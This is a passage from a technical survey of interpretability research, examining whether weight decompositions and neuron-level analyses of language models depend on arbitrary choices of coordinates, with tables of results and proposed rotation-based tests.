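| Squared difference between the weights and the sum of components | The size of each entry of the difference | Rotations, or any change if the difference is zero |
| Training with AdamW, a variant of Adam | The gradient of each coordinate | Reorderings and sign changes of coordinates |

The first row holds because ablating a component means multiplying it by a number, possibly zero, and the result is the same component in every basis. Rotating the residual stream and compensating in all the matrices therefore also leaves the ablated network's output unchanged. The neurons still affect the output error, as they should.

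The squared difference depends more on the choice of basis. In an attention head, we can multiply the value coordinates by 10 and divide the matching columns of W_O by 10 without changing the function. A given relative error in W_V then adds 100 times as much to the squared difference, and one in W_O adds a hundredth as much. This problem disappears if the components add up exactly to the weights. In the language model, the mean squared difference was only 0.0000024, so this term probably had little influence on the directions of the final components, but it could have influenced how training reached them.

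The importances also come from a trained network. In the stochastic method, the network's input is the inner product of v with the activations, which is the same in every basis. The language-model version uses a transformer that takes the activations themselves, with each vector divided by its root-mean-square size. A rotation preserves this size, and the transformer's first matrix could undo the rotation, so the same importances remain possible, though they may not be equally easy to learn.

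The optimizer can make a decomposition depend on the basis even when none of the losses do. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) trained the components with AdamW, and their losses do not prevent rotated copies of a decomposition from diverging during training, as Singh's rotated models did under Adam. Random initialization need not add to this dependence, because independent normal values with equal variance have the same distribution after a rotation. But a particular starting point can still determine which of several equally good solutions training reaches.

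In the discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a critic noted that any 100 independent directions become perpendicular in suitable coordinates. Rank-one components stay rank-one under such a change, so the critic concluded that we may as well assume the directions are perpendicular. A respondent agreed for an exact sum of components, but not for what a network learns. To read one of two unit vectors without interference from the other, a network needs a weight vector of length 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between them. This length is 1 at 90 degrees and about 11.5 at 5 degrees. The two cases are algebraically equivalent, but the second is probably much harder to learn.

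These methods also depend on how the network is divided into layers. Each rank-one subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism that runs through several layers becomes several subcomponents, which researchers must then group. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) group subcomponents that tend to be necessary on the same tokens. This grouping can miss an attention mechanism whose query and key parts work at different tokens. The team rarely used the grouping in their analyses because the individual subcomponents were usually interpretable.

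### Parts that always work together

For some groups of components, any invertible G still works. If a network needs every component of a group on every input, all their importances are 1, so training never ablates them and only their sum affects the output. Replacing U with UG and Vᵀ with G⁻¹Vᵀ changes neither that sum nor the penalties. Examples are the two subcomponents of the inserted identity matrix and the 50 subcomponents of W_out.

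Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept that such subcomponents need not align with any particular basis, and think this does no harm because the subcomponents always act together. That is a good answer if we treat the group as one mechanism, but it means that an individual subcomponent has no meaning, however easy it may be to interpret.

The matrix M shows how this differs from the rank condition. If x₁ and x₂ are never zero and vary independently, and the network needs all four outputs, it always needs two rank-one components. The original pair and the pair from M′ score the same. The rank condition still separates outputs 1 and 2 from outputs 3 and 4, because it doesn't depend on the data. Parameter decomposition can find mechanisms that share all their outputs, as in the pentagon, but it can miss separate mechanisms that are always in use.

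Language models have components of this kind. The two subcomponents for attention to recent tokens mattered on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens. According to a reply in the online discussion of the method by Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. Circuits that are always active together would cause the same difficulty, even if they were rarely active.

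### Do repeated runs agree?

If the losses determined a single set of components, runs from different random starts should all find it. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) decomposed their language model five times. They matched each component in one run to the most similar component in another and averaged the cosine similarities, so a score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The comparison also includes transcoders, which are separate networks with sparsely active units, trained to imitate MLP layers.

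| Objects compared | Average best similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Write directions u | 0.48 |
| Read directions v | 0.52 |
| Whole components uvᵀ | 0.28 |
| Untrained u and v | 0.13 |
| Untrained whole components | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |

The agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Whole components score lower partly because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. Transcoders trained on each layer's output agree much better, but this does not make them more faithful, since a method can produce the same wrong result every time.

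The number of components was more stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the method's capacity from half to four times the original, it always used about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents, counting those active at least once per million tokens. The transcoders used more units whenever they had more capacity. So the decompositions had roughly the same number of parts, but many of the directions differed, as can also happen with two decompositions of an identity map.

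Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions instead of one correct set. That is plausible for groups that always act together, but it does not establish how much of the disagreement comes from them. Incomplete training would also lower the scores.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* compares these causes and adds another. The directions that W_Q and W_K write could rotate together, and the queries and keys would still match. This is possible because the coordinates within an attention head can be chosen freely, although rotary position encoding restricts the choice. Adversarial ablation should limit this rotation, because it mixes ablated and original matrices, and a rotated W_K no longer matches the original W_Q. Even so, in the paper's experiments, the write directions in W_Q and W_K agreed less well between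 runs than other directions did.

### Decomposing only part of a model's behaviour

The same paper reduces the compute needed by decomposing only the weights that matter for chosen inputs. Training only on those inputs would leave the components arbitrary in every direction the inputs don't reach, so the targeted method also trains on ordinary text. A full-rank remainder holds the parts of the weights that don't matter for the chosen inputs, and it stays active on the ordinary text.

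One experiment used two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". On the four-layer model, two runs found very similar read directions. The targeted decomposition had 77 subcomponents, whereas the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. One reason for the smaller number is that two components can merge if their responses stay in a fixed ratio on the chosen inputs. For instance, if u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ always multiply their write directions by the same number on those inputs, a single component that writes u₁ + u₂ can replace both. Using a narrow set of inputs therefore takes less compute and makes the result easier to reproduce, but coarser.

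In a larger test, the target was CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. The targeted method found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7 percent of the full decomposition's compute. A model with only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on other languages. Preliminary evidence suggests that the method missed some backup mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms can produce an output by itself, the penalty favours keeping only one.

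The most convincing experiment edited a 12-layer model in a way that training had not covered. The researchers swapped the write directions of subcomponents specific to the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", after adjusting their scale. The model then completed the first prompt with "pd" and the second with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The swap involved only two pairs of subcomponents, the only ones the researchers tried, and a short memorised phrase is an easy case. Still, it shows that the read and write directions can be useful for editing a computation even if the decomposition as a whole is not unique.

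### Using activations to choose the components

*Weights Read and Write Features* starts from the objection that weights alone don't determine which components a model uses. Its method learns features that describe the residual stream, with only a few active on each token. Each feature switches one rank-one weight component on or off. Training penalizes errors in reconstructing the stream from the features and the weight matrix's output from the active components. Both errors are squared distances, so rotating the stream leaves them unchanged, but other changes of basis generally alter them.

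The paper compares the new method with the adversarial one on a single MLP matrix from the language model Gemma-2-2B. A language model judge was given four examples on which a component was active and one from another component, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62 percent of the time for the new method and 20 percent for the adversarial method, which is the rate expected from guessing. The average overlap between the tokens that activated two components was 0.03 for the new method and 0.44 for the adversarial one.

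This result counts seriously against the adversarial method at that scale, but some of the failure may come from the method's training signal, which has to pass through all the later layers. Adding a loss on the matrix's own output improved the method's interpretability, though it remained behind. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) had found scores comparable to those of transcoders on their own four-layer model, once they ignored very small importances.

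The new method also drops two requirements: that the components add up to the original weights, and that the network still works when any combination of idle components is ablated. The paper reports that adding losses to enforce these requirements had mixed or negative effects. The components are therefore easier to interpret, but there is less assurance that together they account for the model's actual weights.

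## Are neurons better units than other directions?

Decomposing weights takes a lot of compute because the method has to search for its components. An analyst could skip the search and study each MLP's neurons, since the nonlinearity fixes them as a privileged basis. But these neurons may not match the network's features, which are the properties of the input it represents, such as the language of a text. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

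We therefore need experiments to tell whether neurons make good units, and these experiments should compare neurons with other directions. If 60 percent of a layer's neurons have a clear meaning, this favours neurons only if fewer than 60 percent of other directions have one.

Let h be the vector of a layer's activations, with one entry per neuron. For any direction q of length one, the inner product q·h is the activation of a hypothetical unit that points along q. A rotation Q replaces all the neurons with such units, whose activations are the entries of Qh. This only redescribes the activations. The network still computes with neurons, so its weights don't need to change. An analyst can compare neurons with a random rotation to see whether they are special, or with the best rotation for some purpose to see how much worse neurons are for that purpose.

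"Better" can refer to three properties, which discussions of neurons often run together:

- Sparse activity means that only a few units matter on any one input.
- Describable meaning means that a short description predicts when a unit is active or what it contributes.
- Disjoint supports means that separate computations use separate units, as a split requires.

A unit can have any of these properties without the others, and most of the evidence concerns sparse activity and describable meaning.

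### Early tests on image classifiers

The first well-known comparison found no advantage for neurons. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a neuron and did the same for random directions in the same layer. The images in each set seemed to share a theme, so the paper concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

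Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing a given concept, such as a lamp or a dog, and checked whether a unit was active in the same regions. As they gradually rotated a layer of the image classifier AlexNet, its units matched fewer and fewer distinct concepts, although the rotated layer contained the same information.

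The measures differ enough to explain the conflict. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images with the highest activations and judged them by eye, and people can find a theme in almost any set of similar pictures. Bau and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance and scored each unit over a whole collection of images. Bau and colleagues' test is stronger, though it can only detect concepts that someone has labelled.

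Another test compares two networks trained from different random starts, which requires no labels. If the choice of axes were arbitrary, neurons in the two networks would match no better than rotated units would. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that ResNet20 image classifiers matched significantly better in their own coordinates than in rotated ones, and that the match weakened gradually as the rotation increased. This fits the earlier finding of Godfrey and colleagues that reordering and rescaling neurons is enough to join half of one network to half of another with a modest loss of accuracy.

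Neurons can be better units than random directions without being the only workable basis or the best one. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) randomly rotates a layer and then trains the later layers to undo the rotation. It concludes that the basis matters, but that a network does not need one unique basis to reach the same accuracy. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on the principal components of the activations, a basis chosen from the data.

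### Why researchers turned to learned features

Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Most features then cannot have a neuron to themselves. The pentagon network is a small example.

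If superposition is widespread, no rotation can fix it, because a rotation of n neurons gives only n units. Sparse autoencoders therefore learn a larger set of directions. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

where g is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, W_enc is a learned matrix, and b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets. The vector f has many more entries than x, and each entry is the strength of one learned feature. A second matrix rebuilds x from f. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with only a few active features. If we rotate x, the autoencoder can rotate its weights to match and obtain the same features, so the method gives neurons no special role.

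By 2023 the evidence against neurons as units in language models looked strong. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated study at OpenAI, which Cammarata had started, found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

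Learned features also have drawbacks. They reproduce the activations imperfectly, which leaves an error that nobody can interpret. A concept may split into several features, or one feature may absorb part of another. High interpretability scores are weak evidence that the features matter, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for autoencoders trained on random networks.

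### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) directly compared neurons with learned features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. A circuit here is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. In the main task, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence types, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They kept the highest-ranked units and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

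A good circuit passes two tests. If we replace every unit outside it with its average activation, the model should still prefer the right verb. If we replace the units inside it instead, the preference should disappear. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests and were about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. One neuron at two positions in a sentence counts as two units, so the number of different neurons may be lower.

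The result depends on which activations count as neurons and on the method used to rank units. Earlier studies had used the output of the MLP, after W_out, as their "neuron" baseline. Circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the hidden units. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity fixes the coordinates of the hidden units but not those of the output. That is plausible, but W_out also compresses the neurons into a smaller space, so the basis is not the only difference. With Integrated Gradients, an older ranking method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than learned features did.

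Arora and colleagues do not compare neurons with a rotation of the same hidden units. Their preferred ranking method, RelP, would make such a comparison easy to interpret. It scores each unit by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. A layer's scores therefore add up to the inner product of the change and gradient vectors. Rotation leaves inner products unchanged, so the total score is the same in every rotated basis. If neurons are special, the total should be concentrated in far fewer units in the neuron basis than in a random one.

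The circuits also suggest that some neurons have a recognisable role. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to link Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores on this question, selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. When they changed the activations of one group at a time, the model's top answer changed for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons affect the answer, but it doesn't show how describable a typical neuron is, because the 23 were chosen for their descriptions.

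### How many neurons does a token need?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) measured how sparsely neurons activate on ordinary text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, in which many small MLPs, called experts, replace each large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

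This shows that the model needs few of its expert neurons at once, but it doesn't compare neurons with other directions. For each token, the experiment kept 320 of 4,096 activations per layer. If we rotate a vector of this size at random, its entries look like draws from a normal distribution, and keeping only the largest 320 preserves about 38 percent of its squared length. Neurons very likely do better than this, but so would the neurons of an untrained network. In a ReLU layer with normally distributed inputs, half the activations are zero, and the largest 7.8 percent, the same fraction as in the experiment, account for about 57 percent of the squared length. Any advantage in sparsity that neurons have over randomly rotated directions therefore comes partly from the nonlinearity, not only from training.

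inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons a model had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

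| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even the lower share is well above the 7.8 percent in the Goodfire experiment, so the Goodfire figure does not apply to dense models.

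It also leaves out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. This expert is active on every token, alongside the experts that the router chooses, and the ablation left it untouched. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the ablation kept about 18 percent of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12 percent of them was enough to stay within the 2.9 percent limit. This correction weakens the headline number, but the activity is still fairly sparse.

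This growth with model size is a serious problem for reading a model neuron by neuron, since 286,000 neurons per token is far too many to inspect. But it isn't evidence that other directions are better units, because a larger model may do more on each token, and inneratom-ai did not measure how many rotated units or learned features the same models would need. The post invited Goodfire to point out mistakes but had no comments a day after it appeared.

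### Can we describe what a neuron does?

Cammarata's essay makes the boldest claim about meaning. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

Neurons look cleaner when we count their positive and negative activations, or poles, separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Arora and colleagues describe a neuron whose negative activations mark plural subjects in English and whose positive activations mark what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. This neuron has two functions, one for each pole. Counting the poles separately is reasonable because the sign of the activation determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its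 write direction. But a random direction also has two poles, so a comparison would have to count those separately too.

Cammarata points out that the estimate also depends on how weak an activation one includes and whether closely related meanings count as one job. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons growing into neighbouring meanings in this way. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then learned "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that it combined unrelated things.

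Cammarata also disputes the original evidence for superposition. A well-known circuit in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata now finds that nothing reads the combination. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata judges 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. These results undermine one example of superposition and show that architecture can affect how well features line up with neurons. They don't show that superposition is rare in language models, and the 90 percent estimate is a share of neuron poles, so it doesn't compare neurons with other directions.

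Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions in a way that depends less on judgement. Automated research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a separate model used it to make predictions. The model distinguished passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. It also estimated the neuron's activation token by token, and where the neuron was strongly active, using these estimates in its place repaired 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing it. New text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

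The 73 percent is the most informative of these figures because it is measured against the model's own performance. The 95 percent is easier to achieve. Random text seldom contains anything close to the neuron's subject, so a vague description may be enough to distinguish it from text that does.

To find out how many roles a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This part of their work includes random-direction baselines, the right kind of control for a claim about neurons as units. The prediction and simulation scores measure only how well a description works for a neuron. A good score would favour neurons over other directions only if descriptions of random directions, written with the same effort, scored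 worse.

The answer also depends heavily on the text used for testing. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to both Goodfire publications, is mainly about which prompts and documents the results rest on. The post runs no experiment, but it lists inputs that would make a harder test, including patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, nonsense text and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a description that works only on ordinary text would miss many of the cases they care about.

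### The part played by the router

In a mixture of experts, a neuron can look selective because the router has already selected its inputs. An expert that receives mostly punctuation will have neurons that respond mostly to punctuation, whatever their weights are.

Inneratom-ai checked this in two such models. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sent them. Inneratom-ai then replaced the router's groups with groups made by k-means clustering, and the neurons looked almost as selective on those. Much of the apparent selectivity in these models therefore comes from sorting the tokens into groups. This may not be true of the model that Tigges and colleagues used, which Inneratom-ai did not check and where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

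The finding complicates an earlier result. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) used sparse probing, which tries to detect a concept from only a few neurons, and found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. The difference grew as the router sent each token to a smaller fraction of the experts. This could mean that experts learn cleaner neurons, or that each neuron receives a narrower range of inputs.

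A rotation within each expert could distinguish between the two explanations, because the rotated units would receive exactly the same tokens as the neurons. If the rotated units looked just as selective as the neurons, the selectivity would come from the router. If the neurons looked more selective, at least some of the selectivity would come from the neurons themselves.

### What a neuron adds

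We can also describe a neuron by its output. The inputs that activate it may vary widely, but it always writes to the residual stream along the same line, given by its column of W_out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap therefore examine what neurons contribute. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

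One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, since it is active both for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. But its output has the same effect in both cases, making the word "John" more likely. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John".

The 1 percent is a share of the cases in which a neuron is active, so it is not directly comparable with Cammarata's 90 percent of neuron poles. The standard for calling something polysemantic is also stricter, since two concepts have to appear in the output at the same time. The result is evidence against the idea that neurons write arbitrary mixtures, but one output could still serve several unrelated purposes.

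Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This suggests that the layers read the stream in a similar way, which helps an analyst relate neurons in different layers. But the stream carries any vector forward unchanged unless a later block adds something to cancel it. Random directions might therefore keep their effects across layers too, and the stability is due more to the stream than to anything particular to neurons.

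A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compares neurons with directions trained for a particular purpose. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' write directions to the stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results are useful even where neurons are not the best directions, because the neurons need no extra training.

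### A rotation test on twelve language models

The most complete rotation test in a language model so far examines the residual stream instead of MLP neurons. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compares the stored coordinates of each of 12 models, from six families, with random rotations and with the best rotation found.

Their method measures how well single coordinates match a target, such as the coordinates of another model. For each target coordinate, they find the coordinate in the first model that correlates with it most strongly on one set of sentences. They then measure that pair's correlation on different sentences and average over all target coordinates. A rotation preserves the distances between activation vectors, so any resulting change in the score must come from the choice of axes.

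Between pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 in the stored coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was small, but it occurred in all 12 pairs. Two copies of one model trained from different random starts had a higher correlation, 0.30, which fell by a similar amount after rotation.

De Varda and colleagues repeated the test with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Random rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. They also tested linguistic properties such as correct grammar, word endings and how pleasant a word's meaning is. The stored coordinates matched each property better than random rotations did, both on average and in at least 9 of the 12 models. In every model, a linear readout of the properties concentrated its weights on fewer units in the stored coordinates than after random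 rotation.

The best rotation beat the stored coordinates in every model and for every target. For the linguistic properties, a single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each property. De Varda and colleagues call the stored coordinates "partially canonical", and these results justify stressing "partially".

Since the network's function has no preferred basis for the stream, this advantage probably comes from training. In small models, the gap between stored and rotated coordinates averaged 0.003 at the start of training, indistinguishable from zero, and grew to 0.014 by the end. The Adam optimizer is an obvious candidate for the cause. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a stream coordinate could get its meaning from a few MLP neurons that write strongly to it, but they did not test this.

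These numbers don't necessarily apply to MLP neurons. Neurons have a nonlinearity that can encourage alignment, as Bird found in small image models, so their advantage over random rotations could be larger. Running the same test on hidden units would show whether it is.

### Clean neurons can still share their work

The table lists which properties the 2026 studies measured and what they used for comparison.

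| Study | Sparse activity | Describable meaning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Yes, for circuits | Yes, in case studies | Learned features and MLP outputs, but no rotation |
| Cammarata | No, in the 90 percent estimate | Yes | None in the 90 percent estimate |
| Tigges and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Random directions, in the analysis of roles |
| Shone and Dunlap, Part 1 | No, in the 1 percent result | Yes, for outputs | None in the 1 percent result |
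| inneratom-ai | Yes | No, but tested selectivity | Other models and other groupings of tokens, but no rotation |
| Herbst and colleagues | No | Yes, by sparse probing | Neurons in dense models |
| de Varda and colleagues | Only for readout weights | Yes, for chosen properties | Random and best rotations of the residual stream |

None of these measurements tests whether supports are disjoint. The neuron that adds "John" has a clear meaning, but the model uses it for both a computer program and a Gospel. The two computations overlap at that neuron, although a description of its output would not show this. Deleting the neuron to remove one fact could damage the other.

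Sparse activity doesn't rule out overlap either. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5 percent of its neurons on each token. If the neurons for two tokens were chosen independently and at random, the tokens would still share about 61,000. If each token used 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, two tokens would share 25 per layer by chance.

The mechanisms of M, by contrast, have disjoint supports, but both are active whenever x₁ and x₂ are nonzero, and the matrix gives its outputs no meaning that a person could put into words. An analyst who wants to edit one mechanism without affecting another needs disjoint supports more than a good description.

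Arora and colleagues' circuits could be used to test directly whether neurons separate unrelated tasks better than other directions do. One could trace the circuits for two unrelated tasks, count the neurons they share, and remove one circuit to see how much the other task suffers. One could then repeat this in rotated coordinates, with circuits of the same size, and compare the results.

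## How can one tell whether a split is an artefact of the coordinates?

An analyst can test a proposed split in several ways, including by rotating the coordinates. The table lists six of these tests in order. The early ones take little effort, and the later ones are hard to interpret without them.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State which coordinates the computation fixes | The other tests have a definite meaning | Nobody can yet say whether the split is an artefact |
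| 2. Change the free coordinates and run the method again | The result does not depend on how the weights are stored | The criterion or the search depends on the coordinates |
| 3. Compare the score with those of random rotations | The chosen coordinates do better than arbitrary ones | Most other bases would do as well |
| 4. Repeat on a network with random weights | Training contributed to the result | The architecture or the data could produce it alone |
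| 5. Remove one mechanism | The others work without it | The mechanisms interact |
| 6. Repeat with other random starts and settings | The result is stable | Several answers fit, or the search is unreliable |

### State which coordinates are free

A split is an artefact of the coordinates if it appears or vanishes with a choice of basis that the computation does not depend on, so the analyst must first state which choices those are. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) likewise argues that researchers across the field should state which symmetries their methods assume, where a symmetry is a change of description that should leave the meaning of an explanation intact.

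For W_in in a ReLU transformer, the allowed changes of basis are reordering and rescaling the neurons and rotating the residual stream. Sometimes knowing the allowed changes already settles the question. Each head's part of W_V, for example, always splits completely under the changes allowed for it, so no test is needed.

The analyst should also choose the score, the data and the threshold for success at this stage, because an analyst who has seen the results can easily find a measure on which a favoured split does well.

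### Change the free coordinates and run the method again

One can test a split by applying a random change of basis that the network allows, such as a rotation Q of the stream, and rewriting the weights to match. After checking that the network's outputs stay the same up to rounding error, one then runs the method on the rewritten network and translates its results back, so that a read direction v′ becomes Qᵀv′. If the split is not an artefact of the coordinates, the translated split should match the original.

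*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) summarises the reasoning behind such tests. If two internal descriptions produce the same behaviour, any difference between their explanations comes from the interpreter's choice of representation.

For example, suppose an analyst ranks the directions that an attention head reads by the singular values of W_V, and W_V has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second input direction ranks first. Multiplying the first value coordinate by 10 and dividing the matching column of W_O by 10 doesn't change the head's output, but W_V now has rows (10, 0) and (0, 2), which reverses the ranking, so the ranking fails the test. A ranking by the singular values of W_O W_V passes because the factor of 10 cancels.

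A method that starts from random numbers gives somewhat different results on each run, even in the same coordinates. Repeated parameter decompositions of one language model had an average similarity of only about 0.5 between their read or write directions. For that method, a similarity of 0.5 after a rotation would pass the test. The comparison requires several runs in each basis.

When the results differ by more than that, it helps to translate the original split into the new coordinates and score it there. If its score changes, the criterion depends on the coordinates. If its score stays the same, the difference comes from the search, perhaps because it uses Adam, and the original split may still be sound.

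A split's failure to survive a change of basis counts against it only if the choice of basis was free. For instance, the output rotation that destroys the split of M does not count against that split if the outputs feed ReLU neurons.

*Causality is Key* also objects to relying on symmetries alone, because it is often unclear what practical error results when a method violates a symmetry, and because focusing on the symmetries people find natural could hide other structure that affects behaviour. The outlier coordinates of the residual stream are a mild example of information that this test discards. They disappear under a free rotation, but they are evidence about how Adam trained the network.

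### Near-splits need a measure of length

Trained weights seldom satisfy the rank condition exactly, so in practice an analyst has to look for near-splits. Suppose small errors change M to

```
        in1    in2
out1     1     0.01
out2     2    −0.01
out3     0     1
out4     0     3
```

Outputs 1 and 2 now have rank two, and outputs 3 and 4 have rank one. These ranks add up to three, but the whole matrix has rank two, so it does not split under the exact test. But the singular values of the first group are about 2.24 and 0.013. If we treat 0.013 as zero, the group has approximate rank one, and we recover the two mechanisms.

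If we measure the second input in a unit 100 times larger, its coordinate shrinks by a factor of 100, and its column grows by the same factor to compensate. The first group becomes (1, 1) and (2, −1), with singular values of about 2.30 and 1.30. The smaller value is now too large relative to the other to treat as zero, so the near-split is gone, although the map is the same.

An exact split cannot be an artefact of the input coordinates, because whether a row is a combination of others does not depend on the input basis, including its units. Whether a row is "almost a combination" of others depends on how length is measured, since "almost" means that the error is short.

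Engineers have long had this problem. Drmač (2020), in *Numerical methods for accurate computation of the eigenvalues of Hermitian matrices*, warns that a small matrix entry may be noise or a relevant physical quantity, and that people who call it negligible often forget that its size depends on the units. One of the review's examples is a model of a physical system with inputs, outputs and internal variables. Changing the units of the internal variables leaves the relation between inputs and outputs the same, but can change the numerical rank of matrices engineers use to judge whether the system can be controlled.

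A similar problem arose in research on why neural networks generalise, because the flatness of a minimum depends on the coordinates. Many researchers had linked good generalisation to flat minima, points where the loss rises slowly in every direction. The loss θ² has a second derivative of 2, but if we write ψ = 10θ, the same loss is ψ²/100 and its second derivative is 0.02, which makes the minimum look a hundred times flatter.

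Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace the inconsistency to an unstated measure of length that people lose when they change coordinates. If a step of one in θ has squared length 1, a step of one in ψ has squared length 1/100. Dividing each second derivative by the matching squared length gives 2 in both coordinates. Likewise, if we keep the original lengths in the altered M, we recover the singular value of 0.013 in any units.

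This makes the answer consistent but not necessarily right. Kristiadi and colleagues show that the correction works for any measure of length, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one measure over another. The analyst needs a measure that relates to what the network does.

For inputs from the residual stream, the architecture allows only rotations, which preserve lengths and singular values. But RMSNorm's learned scales must first be multiplied into the weight matrix. If the scale of the second coordinate were 100, stored rows of (1, 0.01) and (2, −0.01) would act on the normalised stream as (1, 1) and (2, −1), and the apparent near-split would be an artefact of storing the scales separately from the weights.

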